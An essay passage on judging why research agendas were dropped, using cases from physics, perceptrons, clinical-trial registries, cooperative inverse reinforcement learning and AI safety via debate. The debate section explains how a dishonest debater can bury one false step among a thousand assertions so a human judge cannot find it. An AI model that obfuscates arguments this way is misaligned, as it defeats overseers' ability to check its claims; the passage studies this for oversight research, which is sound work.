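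The cosmic background radiation was harder for the steady-state theory to explain. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported a faint microwave signal of equal strength from every direction. Physicists had predicted that a hot early universe would leave behind something like it, but the steady-state theory had no such early period. Hoyle and others suggested that the signal was starlight absorbed and re-emitted by dust. But in 1990, measurements by the COBE satellite showed that its spectrum matches that of a body at a single temperature extremely closely, which is very hard to achieve with light from many stars and dust at different distances. Hoyle helped develop a modified steady-state theory in the 1990s, but it persuaded few cosmologists.

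Astronomers rejected the original steady-state theory about sixty years ago, and the rejection has held since. It rested on more than one measurement, so anyone who wanted to keep the theory needed one excuse for the radio sources and an unrelated one for the background radiation.

### Perceptrons

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, a simple neural network that learns to sort pictures or other data into two classes. In the simplest case, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and gives a positive answer if the total exceeds a threshold. Whenever it makes a mistake, a rule adjusts the weights. If any set of weights can sort the examples correctly, the rule is guaranteed to find one.

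For some tasks there is no such set. Suppose a perceptron with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, should give a positive answer when exactly one of them is 1. With weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t, this requires:

- t ≥ 0, so that the answer is negative when both inputs are 0
- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, so that either input alone gives a positive answer
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, so that both together give a negative one

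But if both weights are greater than t, their sum is greater than 2t, and 2t is at least t. The conditions contradict each other, so no amount of training can find weights that satisfy them all.

In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved much more general results of this kind. Rosenblatt's perceptrons had fixed detectors that took input from parts of a picture and passed their results to the adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert showed, for example, that such a machine cannot determine whether the number of black dots is odd unless at least one detector takes input from the whole picture.

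The theorems are correct, but they concern networks with only one layer of adjustable weights. An extra layer solves the two-input problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a final unit gives a positive answer if the first is on and the second is off. Researchers already knew that deeper networks could solve such problems, but they lacked a good way to train them because they couldn't tell from an error in the final answer which inner weights to change. Minsky and Papert wrote that extending perceptrons to more layers would probably be "sterile", but called this an intuitive judgment and recommended research to confirm or reject it.

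Research on neural networks also declined partly because symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit statements and rules, was attracting much more money from American military funders, and because Rosenblatt died in 1971. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who studied the controversy in the 1990s, argued that the proofs alone did not establish that neural networks had no future. The view that they did became the official one as symbolic AI gained money and authority, and historians revised it after neural networks returned.

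They returned mainly because researchers found a training method called backpropagation. It uses units that respond smoothly instead of switching on and off, so calculus can determine how much a small change in any weight would alter the error. Paul Werbos described its use for neural networks in 1974, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. With far more data and computing power, networks trained this way became the basis of today's language models.

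Minsky and Papert thus refuted perceptrons with one layer of adjustable weights as a general solution, and their refutation still holds. Deeper networks were intractable because there was no method for training them, and the lack of funding made it less likely that anyone would find one. Someone who remembered only that Minsky and Papert had "disproved neural networks" would have had no reason to look for such a method.

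### What people could have known at the time

In two of these cases, a careful reader could have noticed at the time that the evidence, though good, covered less than people thought. Freedberg and Barron's warning about the stain was already in print in 1954, and Minsky and Papert said in 1969 that they had no proof about deeper networks. Another researcher could have quickly checked the ulcer theory by examining some samples with a better stain, but testing deeper networks required someone to invent a way to train them first.

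The evidence against the steady-state theory challenged its core assumption, that the universe always looks the same. Under any version of the theory, there could not have been many more radio sources in the past. FitzGerald's calculations about mercury, in contrast, were evidence against only one shape of vortex.

The vortex atom and the bootstrap were much harder to tell apart. Both were meant to explain everything with almost no adjustable numbers. Both were too difficult to calculate with, and supporters of each could reasonably say that it needed more time. The clearest difference was that the bootstrap's principles did not depend on its boldest claim. In 1961 the physicist Gregor Wentzel compared abandoning field theory for the S-matrix to giving up statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, and using only thermodynamics, which describes heat without them.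 Van Leeuwen reports that Wentzel meant this as a criticism, but thermodynamics remains extremely useful. Less of the vortex atom theory could be kept, because without the fluid there would be no vortices.

This difference could have suggested that parts of the bootstrap would survive, but not when or how. None of the revivals came from continuing the old work for longer. Rattazzi and Rychkov asked an easier question and had a new formula, Warren and Marshall looked for bacteria in a different way, and neural networks needed a training method and later much faster computers. A funder who paid in 1975 for another ten years of the same bootstrap calculations might well have got nothing for the money.

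### Why the cases give no rate of error

These stories do not show that scientists often abandon good ideas, because revived theories make much better stories. Suppose scientists abandon 1,000 theories, 950 rightly and 50 wrongly. If historians write about 40% of the wrongly abandoned theories but only 2% of the others, they will describe 20 mistakes and 19 correct decisions. Someone who reads all their work will think about half of the decisions were mistakes, when the true figure is 5%.

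The historian Kragh criticizes a 1980s project that tested general claims about scientific change against sixteen historical cases, objecting that the choice of cases was rather arbitrary and that others would have given a different result. Kragh also quotes Gold, who wrote in 1956, while the steady-state theory was still in dispute, that analogies from the history of science are no better a guide than past games of roulette are to the next one. Kragh thinks Gold went too far, but agrees that it is very difficult to draw practical lessons from such varied cases.

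Radomski and colleagues think a whole community quite rarely rejects a good theory prematurely. They argue that some scientists usually disagree and the result is a controversy. The best-known exceptions besides ulcers are Mendel's genetics and Wegener's theory of continental drift. Their argument is plausible for large fields, but an agenda with five researchers can disappear without any controversy.

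Their short list also contains only mistakes that somebody later corrected. If nobody did for a good theory what Warren or Rychkov did, it looks the same today as one that deserved to be forgotten. The number of such theories is unknown, so the true rate of error could be higher or lower than the known cases suggest.

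## How to find out why an agenda was really dropped

When an agenda stopped only two years ago, an outsider has to rely on the papers, perhaps an announcement, some online discussion, and what its members did next, because there are no later discoveries to go by. These sources are often enough to narrow down why it was dropped, if one looks at each claim separately and doesn't rely on the announcement alone.

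Start by listing the agenda's five claims and writing the evidence against each one beside it. Suppose a newcomer to the town that needs water finds that the council's minutes record only that it "ended drilling because of cost". After reading the drilling logs and the council's letters, the newcomer might write:

| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Existence: the valley has an aquifer | Four dry holes |
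| Method: test bores will reach it | The same four holes, two of which stopped short because the drill jammed |
| Sufficiency: it would supply the town | None, because nobody found any water to test |
| Comparison: wells cost less than a pipeline | A low quote from a pipeline company |
| Schedule: the work can finish in time and within budget | Drilling costs doubled after the fourth hole |

The evidence is good on cost but poor on water, which fits the minutes. "None" in the third row means the claim is untested, not that it is sound. Five questions help identify which of these claims led to the decision.

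### Did a result occur that the agenda had ruled out?

A failed prediction is the best sign that an agenda was refuted, provided that the prediction came before the result and followed from a core assumption. The prediction should appear in a document older than the result, such as the founding paper or a grant proposal. Google DeepMind's team made its prediction about sparse autoencoders easy to find by publishing it.

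Critics sometimes credit an agenda with predictions it never made, and supporters sometimes weaken a prediction after it fails. The absence of a failed prediction is harder to interpret. The agenda may have passed demanding tests, nobody may have tested it, or its claims may have been too vague to rule anything out. It helps to ask what result would have counted against the agenda and whether anyone could have obtained it.

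### Would the objection survive another twenty years, or ten times the money?

It helps to ask whether more resources would remove the stated objection. If they would, the objection concerns the schedule claim. A bigger budget would resolve "drilling is too expensive" but not "the water is too salty to drink." This question is useful when there is little documentation, because one can ask it about a single sentence in an announcement.

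Some obstacles look like a shortage of resources but grow faster than any budget. If a calculation takes twice as long for each extra object it includes, ten times the computing power allows only three more objects. Other obstacles look permanent only because nobody has thought of a way around them, as with the training of deep neural networks in 1969. Asking the question also shows only what kind of objection was made, and the objection may still be mistaken.

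### Do those who left still use the ideas?

People who dropped an agenda for lack of time or money have no particular reason to change their minds about the theory. They often keep using its concepts, recommend its papers to students, or return to the work when they get a grant. If they avoid its ideas even where using them would take little effort, they have probably come to doubt them.

People can use part of an agenda without believing in the rest, as J. J. Thomson did with his calculations about vortex rings. The significance of such use depends on whether former members still rely on the disputed claim or only on a tool that came with it. Their silence about the ideas is weak evidence, since a new employer may have no use for them or may not allow publication. The former members who are easiest to follow are those who stayed in research, and they may think better of the old agenda than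 those who left the field.

### Do rivals face the same difficulty?

If every approach to a problem stalls at the same point, the problem itself is probably hard, but if others got past that point, the fault is more likely in the agenda or its execution. Briel, Speich and colleagues (2019) made this kind of comparison systematically for medical trials. *Comparison of randomized controlled trials discontinued or revised for poor recruitment* matched completed trials with trials on the same research question that had trouble finding patients, to understand why recruitment had gone badly.

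Research agendas seldom have such a close match. A rival that succeeded may have had ten times the staff or an easier version of the problem. Rivals that all stalled may have shared a mistaken assumption, as the chemists who tested Prout's theory of atomic weights did.

### Has the stated reason changed?

A later explanation for dropping an agenda deserves to be taken seriously if new evidence emerged after the earlier one. If only time has passed, the earlier explanation is usually better, because people forget details and shorten their stories. Later summaries of MIRI's 2020 decision, for example, left out the possibility that the theory was flawed.

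An explanation that never changes may still be wrong, since later writers may all have copied the first announcement. The most valuable account is early, detailed, and from someone who had something to lose by giving it. When members of a group give different reasons at the same time, they may all be telling the truth, because people can agree to stop for different reasons.

### "We ran out of time" and "it failed"

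Researchers whose idea was refuted have several motives for saying that they ran out of time. Saying so protects the reputation of their earlier papers and of the funder who paid for them, spares colleagues who still believe in the idea, and makes it easier to ask for money again. They also don't need an experiment to support the claim. Many who say it are sincere, since someone who has spent ten years on a theory may find it easier to believe that the work needed fifteen than that the theory was wrong.

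The opposite mislabelling happens when an agenda loses money or interest and people say it failed scientifically. A new director who wants to move staff to other work can end the argument by telling them the old approach failed. A funder whose priorities have changed may find it easier to defend a refusal on scientific grounds. People who left for better pay may prefer to remember a flaw in the theory, and rivals for the same grants benefit if others believe the theory was flawed.

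The word "failed" is also ambiguous. *Drug repurposing*, a review of why companies shelve drugs, mentions an experimental cancer drug called Thymitaq. Studies found it "clearly active", but its maker dropped it because it did not improve on other treatments enough to justify the investment. Anyone who hears only that Thymitaq failed may wrongly conclude that it did nothing against cancer.

An admission of error is usually better evidence than a complaint about time, because fewer people have a motive to make it falsely. As an invented example, suppose that half of all dropped agendas were refuted and the other half ran out of time. Half the groups with a refuted idea admit it, and the other half blame the deadline. Of the groups that ran out of time, 90% say so and 10% wrongly say that their idea was refuted. If a group blames the deadline, there is still a 36% chance that its idea was refuted.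 If it says that the idea was refuted, the chance is 83%. The 83% figure would be much lower if the statement came from a rival or a new director.

The order of events can help show when the stated reason for dropping an agenda is wrong. If the grant ended in March and nobody criticized the theory until June, the criticism probably does not explain why the work stopped. If a bad result came out shortly before the group began to talk about deadlines, the deadlines may be only part of the reason.

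### Why clinical trials stop

Outsiders have checked on a large scale the reasons given for stopping drug trials. Most drug trials test the hypothesis that acting on a particular molecule in the body, called the drug's target, will help people with a particular disease. Like an agenda, a trial can stop because the hypothesis looks wrong, or because the organizers run out of money or cannot find enough patients.

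Organizers of many trials have to register them on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public database run by the US National Library of Medicine. If a trial is suspended (halted but possibly resuming), terminated (halted for good) or withdrawn (halted before anyone enrolled), its entry has a field called "Why Study Stopped", where the organizers give their own explanation. According to the registry's guide, *Protocol Registration Data Element Definitions for Interventional and Observational Studies*, the explanation can be up to 250 characters long and is required for trials that began on or after 18 January 2017.

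Many of the reasons given for ending clinical trials are not very informative. *Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* (Williams, Tse and colleagues, 2015) examines the registry entries for 905 terminated trials. Only 21% stopped because of data from the trial itself, and 39% stopped because they enrolled patients too slowly. For 77 trials the organizers cited an unspecified business or strategic decision, and for 93 they gave no reason.

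More recent registry entries are little better. Yerunkar, Carlisle and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring scalable assessment methods for terminated trials in ClinicalTrials.gov*, examined 367 terminated trials at university medical centres in Germany and California. Two-thirds were listed as stopped for non-scientific reasons, and 10% had no reason listed. One entry read only "Protocol modification", so nobody could tell what had gone wrong.

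Even a clear label can cover several causes. *What discontinued trials teach us about trial registration?* reports that in another registry, trouble finding patients was often connected with funding, because recruiting more of them usually takes more money. The "administrative" category in *Discontinuation and nonpublication analysis of chronic pain randomized controlled trials* includes changes in company strategy, encouraging early results from other studies, and advice from the committee that monitors a trial's data. These reasons have very different implications for whether the drug works.

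Asking the researchers may not help much. *Analysis of the discontinuation and nonpublication of neurooncological randomized clinical trials* covers 57 discontinued trials of treatments for brain tumours and related conditions, 33 of which had no reason for stopping listed in the registry. The investigators found email addresses for researchers from 24 of these trials but learned the reason from only two.

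### Checking the stated reasons against genetics

Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, found a way to check the stated reasons for stopping trials without asking anyone. They first trained a language model to classify the short explanations given for 28,561 stopped trials. The training examples were about 3,100 explanations that earlier researchers had classified by hand, plus others the team added, including some from trials stopped by the COVID-19 pandemic. On new examples the model scored between 0.70 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect, depending on which person's classification counted as correct, since people did not always agree with one another.

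The most common reason the trials stopped was that too few people enrolled, at about 37%. Only 7.6% stopped because the drug seemed not to work or the trial seemed futile, and 3.4% because of safety or side effects.

The team then looked for genetic evidence that each drug's target affects the disease. If people with an unusual version of a gene get a disease more often, a drug that acts on the gene's product is more likely to affect that disease. This evidence comes from sources such as studies of large populations, so it does not depend on what the organizers wrote in the registry.

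Trials that stopped for lack of effect had weaker genetic support, as one would expect. Their odds of having support were 0.61 times those in the comparison group. If 20% of the comparison trials had genetic support, about 13% of the trials stopped for lack of effect would have it. But genetic support was also weaker among trials that stopped because of insufficient enrolment, problems with the study design, or business and administrative reasons, though not among those stopped by COVID-19.

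The pandemic is a useful comparison because it interrupted trials of both good and bad drugs, and those interruptions showed no link with genetics. If poor enrolment were equally unrelated to a drug's merits, it should have shown no link either, but it did. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues had not expected this, and they infer that in some of the stopped trials people had lost confidence in the hypothesis, whatever reason they gave.

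This is plausible, but the same pattern could appear even if the stated reasons were true. Doctors who doubt a drug may not encourage their patients to join its trial, so the organizers really do run short of patients. Or trials with weak genetic support may more often be small academic ones, which have more trouble with recruitment anyway. The study's statistical test compares two groups without adjusting for such differences. The result is also an average over thousands of trials, so we can't tell from it which explanations were misleading.

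### The trials that leave no paper

A registry's records are also incomplete. Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence, Characteristics, and Publication of Discontinued Randomized Trials*, instead used the archives of six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada, which had to approve trials before they began. The team followed 1,017 trials approved between 2000 and 2003 for a median of almost twelve years, searching for publications and writing to investigators where the record was unclear.

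Investigators had discontinued 253 of the trials, or about a quarter, most often because of poor recruitment (101 trials). The trials stopped for poor recruitment had typically enrolled only about 41% of the patients they needed. Investigators had told the ethics committee about just 96 of the 253 stops, including about half of those due to harm but fewer than a quarter of those due to poor recruitment.

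About 55% of the discontinued trials remained unpublished, compared with 34% of the completed ones. Among those stopped for poor recruitment, the figure was about 60%. Williams and colleagues found a similar difference in the US registry, where 46% of the trials that stopped because of the data they had collected had published their main results, compared with only 14% of those that stopped for other reasons. Outsiders can therefore read the least about the trials whose hypotheses remain open.

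*Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) repeated the exercise with 326 trials approved in 2012. Investigators had discontinued 30% of them, so stopping early was at least as common as before. But only 21% of all the trials remained unpublished after ten years, compared with 44% of the earlier group, so publication can evidently improve even if the underlying problems do not.

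### What carries over to research agendas

Research agendas have no equivalent of the genetic databases, but a reader can still look for evidence about an agenda's claims from people who had no part in the decision to stop, such as another group's tests or a proof on a related problem. If that evidence was already unfavorable when the group complained of a deadline, the deadline is less likely to be the whole explanation.

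The pandemic comparison is also worth imitating. Some agendas stop for reasons clearly unrelated to their merits, such as the death of a founder or the bankruptcy of a funder. If these agendas look just as promising as those said to have run out of time, the stated reasons become somewhat more credible. But a field like AI alignment has only a few dozen agendas and no common measure of how promising each one was, so nobody could estimate the share of stated reasons that are false as precisely as in medicine.

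A third check is whether work resumes once the stated obstacle is gone. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* examined 312 stopped trials in China, 90 of which had restarted. Problems with the protocol, the written plan of a trial, were the reason for stopping in 31% of the restarted trials but only 13% of all 312. If a group blames a lack of money and returns to its agenda when money becomes available, that supports its explanation. If it gets the money and works on something else, it may have lost confidence in the agenda, or its best people may have moved on.

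Other parts of the method do not transfer to agendas. Before a trial begins, its organizers state the result they will measure and how many patients they need. An agenda has several claims and no single endpoint, and its members can change their goals along the way. It is often unclear when an agenda has ended, because people drift away and a paper may still appear years later. No one keeps a list of all the agendas begun like the one the ethics committees kept of trials, so agendas that disappeared early are easy to miss. Whole drug programmes resemble agendas more closely than single trials do, but their records can also be poor. *Computational integration and meta-analysis of abandoned cardio-(vascular/renal/metabolic) therapeutics discontinued during clinical trials* lists 92 discontinued drugs, 52 of them with no reason given.

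Poor recruitment also means something different for a research agenda than for a drug trial. Some researchers may have stayed away from the agenda because they doubted its theory, whereas patients seldom decide whether to join a trial based on the theory behind the drug.

### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), which is on the forum list of abandoned proposals, is a good case for trying out the questions. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches a person and infers what they want, assuming the person acts as efficiently as possible. In CIRL, the person and the machine play a game in which both are rewarded for achieving what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the person has a reason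 to teach and the machine to learn.

In one of their examples, each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. Someone working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If the machine could infer from this only that the person preferred paperclips, and had started with every value of θ equally likely, it would make 90 more, worth 46.8. But if the person makes one of each, which is worth 0.04 less than two paperclips, the machine can infer that they have little preference between the two and make 50 of each, worth 50, or 3.2 more than the 90 paperclips.

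The existence claim is that people have a definite reward function and know what it is. The original model assumes this without testing it. The method claim is that a machine can learn the reward by playing the game. The sufficiency claim is that a machine built this way would be safe enough in the real world. CIRL also has to work better than other ways of training assistants, and developers have to be able to compute good strategies for realistic problems.

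Most of the recorded doubts concern that last claim. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned from the start that finding the best strategies might still be very hard, even after simplifying the problem. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor and relaxed the assumption that people are rational. But *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that people had still largely dismissed the approach for complex tasks, both because planning while uncertain about the goal seemed computationally intractable and because the machine needs an accurate model of how people behave.

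Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The assistant had to help build a house without seeing the plan. A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Their own system learned to predict rewards and the person's actions, and planned ahead using these predictions. With a simulated partner, it did about 27% of the building and cut the partner's actions from about 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as useful as an expert human.

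This record contains no result that CIRL had ruled out. CIRL's inventors expected the computation to be difficult, so slow progress on large problems did not contradict them.

The objection about computing has been partly answered, but part of it would remain with any computing budget. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) presents the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version of the game. Over many rounds, these earn at least about 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share, unless a standard assumption about the limits of computation is false. This limit applies to the worst case, so an algorithm could still do much better in a game like Minecraft.

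More computing power would not resolve the forum objection about designers' wrong assumptions, because a machine with a wrong model of people can misinterpret them at any speed. The Minecraft study is evidence that designers can model people well enough for building houses, but people's wishes about their lives or their government are much harder to model.

Some of CIRL's inventors kept working on it. Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan co-wrote the 2016, 2018 and 2025 papers, and Russell also co-wrote the 2026 paper. The two latest papers call the approach "assistance games", so someone who searched titles only for the old name would think it had disappeared. Their continued work makes "abandoned" too strong a word, but it is weak evidence that the approach is sound, since inventors often stay loyal to their ideas.

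The main rival to assistance games is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from people's ratings of a model's answers. Raters can be fooled, so RLHF also goes wrong when developers misjudge how people behave. That difficulty therefore seems to come from the problem itself. But RLHF does not have to keep track of what the user might want, so it avoids much of the computation, which gives developers a good practical reason to prefer it. Laidlaw and colleagues envisage using assistance games to train language models instead, but their own comparison was in Minecraft.

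The last question has no answer because nobody announced that they were giving up CIRL, so there is no official reason that could have changed. The fullest explanation comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who were reviving the approach and offering a solution to the obstacles they described. The forum participant stressed wrong assumptions instead. Most likely, researchers outside a small academic group judged CIRL intractable for large problems, and the results since 2025 are a reason to look at it again. But we can't tell from the record whether most of them ever considered it closely or simply used human feedback because it already worked.

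## How to stop work so that others can judge it and resume it

Anyone who wants to know why interest in CIRL faded has to piece the story together from papers and forum comments. A 2023 review of active AI safety agendas described the same difficulty across the field, finding almost no common knowledge of what people had abandoned and why, or of which ideas had merely changed their names. The review tried to record who worked on each agenda, who funded it, what it had produced and who had criticized it, but it included only agendas that somebody had worked on recently, so it could not help much with abandoned ones.

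A group can spare later readers much of this investigation by writing a few pages before it starts work and a few more when it stops.

### Before the work begins

For each of its five claims, a group can write down a result that would count against the claim and what it would do if that result occurred. The council looking for water might have drawn up this plan before hiring a drilling crew:

| Claim | Result that would count against it | What the council would do |
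|---|---|---|
| Existence | Five dry bores to 200 metres, with a rig that has already found water at that depth | Stop, and record the valley as probably dry |
| Method | The rig finds nothing over a known aquifer | Change the rig and keep looking |
| Sufficiency | A neighbour's well in the same rock gives salty water | Stop, unless the town can afford to remove the salt |
| Comparison | A pipeline costs less than the wells | Build the pipeline, and record that the valley may have water |
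| Schedule | No water after eighteen months | Meet to decide whether to continue |

Four of these results could end the drilling, and each would mean something different to the next council.

The last row sets a date for a review but does not commit the council to stopping. At the review, the council compares what has happened with what it wrote down, and must give a reason if it wants to carry on. Until then, the crew does not have to defend the project after every dry hole.

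An automatic stop would close too many slow agendas. In the earlier example of a hard problem, a sound agenda produces a visible result in only 10% of years. A rule that closes any agenda after three years without a result would close 73% of the sound ones, and a ten-year rule would still close 35%. It is better to base the decision on a discriminating test where one exists, such as a small problem with a known answer.

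### Experiments that teach something either way

Particle physicists sometimes justify an expensive experiment with a no-lose theorem, an argument that the experiment will produce valuable knowledge whatever the result. *No-Lose Theorems and the Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2024) examines how these arguments work and when they fail.

The best-known example concerns the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by a 1960s theory of how some other particles get their mass. In 1977 Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker calculated that without it, the probability of certain collisions between W bosons, which carry the weak nuclear force, would grow with energy until it exceeded 1, which is impossible. Either a Higgs boson lighter than about 1,000 GeV or something unknown had to prevent this, so a collider that reached those energies would reveal either the Higgs boson or something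 new.

Physicists disagreed about whether the Large Hadron Collider would find the Higgs boson, but they could still agree that the search was worthwhile. Fischer explains this with a formula for what researchers can expect to learn:

expected gain = P(O₁) × gain from O₁ + P(O₂) × gain from O₂

Suppose a collider will either find a particle, which is the hoped-for result (O₁), or rule it out (O₂). If finding it is worth 10 and ruling it out is worth 8, an optimist who gives the particle an 80% chance expects to gain 9.6, and a sceptic who gives it 20% expects 8.4. If ruling it out were worth nothing, the optimist would expect 8 and the sceptic only 2, and they would probably disagree about whether to build the collider.

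Fischer sets three conditions for a good no-lose theorem. The experiment must be feasible with reasonable effort, the theorem's assumptions must be plausible, and every possible result must be worth knowing. The Higgs search met all three, and physicists found the particle in 2012.

A similar argument for supersymmetry, a theory that gives every known particle a partner, was less successful. Its supporters argued that the mass of the Higgs boson would depend on an implausibly exact coincidence unless there were partners at energies the collider could reach. The collider has found none. But the assumption that such coincidences do not occur in nature was much less secure than the rule that probabilities cannot exceed 1, and physicists responded by repeatedly adjusting how much coincidence they would accept. The experiments excluded some versions of supersymmetry without settling whether the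 general idea was right.

Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders came fairly close to meeting Fischer's conditions. The team had the resources to run the test and learned enough from the failure to redirect its work. The test's weak point was that it assumed a good sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. The team later doubted this assumption.

Few fields can guarantee that an experiment will be informative whatever its result. *Behind the Standard Model*, a physics paper from 2019, calls such guarantees, known as no-lose theorems, exceptional in the history of science, and argues that the discovery of the Higgs boson prevents physicists from formulating new ones. AI alignment has no theory as reliable as the one behind the Higgs search. A research group can still ask what it would conclude if a planned experiment failed, and redesign the experiment if it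 would learn little.

It also helps to check the equipment first. Fischer recalls an experiment in which neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light until the physicists found a faulty connection, so they had learned only about their equipment. Likewise, when a training run fails because of a programming error, a group should record the error and not count the run as evidence against its theory.

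### When the work stops

A closing report should answer four questions:

- What was the obstacle? The description should be precise enough for a stranger to tell whether a new idea overcomes it. "Progress was slow" is not.
- What did the group try? This includes attempts that failed for dull reasons, such as a bug or a lack of computing time, because someone else may want to repeat them.
- Which claims remain untested? Readers tend to assume that a group that worked for years must have tested everything.
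- What change would justify a return? It might be a proof, a cheaper tool, or five more years before the deadline.

The report should answer each question separately, because the explanations entered in the drug-trial registry's single short box were often of little use. If members of the group disagree about an answer, the report should give each opinion.

A 2020 report on AI safety via debate comes close to this standard, although its authors did not present it as a closing report.

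### Debate and the arguments nobody could refute

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems should debate a question in front of a human judge, who would reward the winner. They hoped this method could train systems on tasks too complicated for people to check directly.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with a large change to a computer program. One system writes the change and another reviews it. The reviewer alleges that a certain function gives the wrong answer for a certain input. The first system goes through the function step by step, and the reviewer objects to the step that uses a library of existing code. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of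 the program.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei also argued mathematically that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little computing power can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomical number of steps. However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, then tried debate with people. *Debate update* describes debates about physics problems, judged by people who had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. The dishonest debaters kept finding tricks, and the researchers kept changing the rules to stop them.

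Some debaters evaded criticism by changing the subject. The researchers introduced a fixed format in which each side states its claims and the next round deals with one disputed claim. Other debaters relied on ambiguity. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes gave the example of a debater who used "the iceberg" to include an air bubble in one part of an argument and to exclude it in another. The researchers added cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which meaning will be convenient later. (With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy.) To stop people from asking the same question over and over, the researchers deducted a few points from a debater who chose the next topic. Someone who knew where the opponent's mistake was could expect to win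 the points back.

They found no remedy for what they called the obfuscated arguments problem. It can arise as follows:

1. A dishonest debater has to defend a false claim, F. The debater picks another claim, A, which is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Together these would prove F.
2. Because F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first. Neither debater knows which.
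3. The dishonest debater splits each assertion in the same way, using new claims that are also as likely to be true as false. There are now four assertions, and each has a 25% chance of being the false one.
4. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, of which one is false. The honest debater is sure that there is a mistake but can only guess where. A debate that follows a single path through the argument has about a 0.1% chance of reaching it.

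The judge cannot reject every long argument in which the critic fails to find a mistake, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest critic can say that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly in the dishonest one too. In one honest argument that Barnes and Christiano examined, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater, and they thought this was probably too much to ask of the judge.

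They concluded that people could trust a debate only if the argument was small enough for them to find a single mistake by searching it, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not matter. They had hoped to verify arguments far too large to search.

Their report answers most of the four questions. They stated the conditions under which the problem arises and listed the other problems they had met, with the remedy for each. They said it would help to have either a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find mistakes, or a way to trust what a model has learned from data without having it argue the case. They recommended machine-learning experiments or theory over further trials with people.

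Barnes was more explicit about untested claims in the interview, saying that they had not robustly shown by experiment that debaters can produce such arguments at will. They had constructed a number of them and judged by eye that they would be hard to refute, but had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the mistakes.

The supporting material has not lasted as well. Readers reported that they lacked permission to open some of the linked documents. Barnes also planned a post on how the problem affects iterated amplification, a related method that breaks questions into smaller ones. A reader later could not find that post and asked whether the problem was the main reason interest in iterated amplification had declined.

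### Why the work at OpenAI ended

OpenAI does not seem to have published a reason for ending this work, but two of the people involved made relevant comments. One of them, Barnes, told AXRP in April 2021 that debate looked significantly less powerful than they had hoped, and that no change to the rules would fix this problem, so it needed a completely different approach.

Later that month, Christiano said in *AMA* that he had left OpenAI mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work. He would probably have left sooner, but he was managing the alignment team because Irving had already gone.

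The project had met a serious obstacle and lost senior people at about the same time. The two may be connected, since Barnes and Christiano had recommended theory as one of the next steps, but Christiano had expected to return to theory anyway. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have continued if they had stayed. That uncertainty matters less to someone deciding whether to work on debate than it did for MIRI's 2017 programme, because the technical difficulty is documented whatever the reason for the departures.

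### What others did with the obstacle

Researchers elsewhere could start from the published problem. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen et al., 2024) presents rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable number of steps to win, even against an opponent who can take exponentially more. But according to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could check, which gives up the main attraction of debate. In 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute considered what it would take to show that a system trained by debate was safe. Its paper *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the requirements and makes the remaining gaps the basis of a research agenda.

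Prover-estimator debate, proposed in the same year, changes the second debater's task. The prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim for the next round and marks its probability as too high, too low or about right. The prover gains points if the estimator's probabilities in successive rounds are inconsistent in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities.

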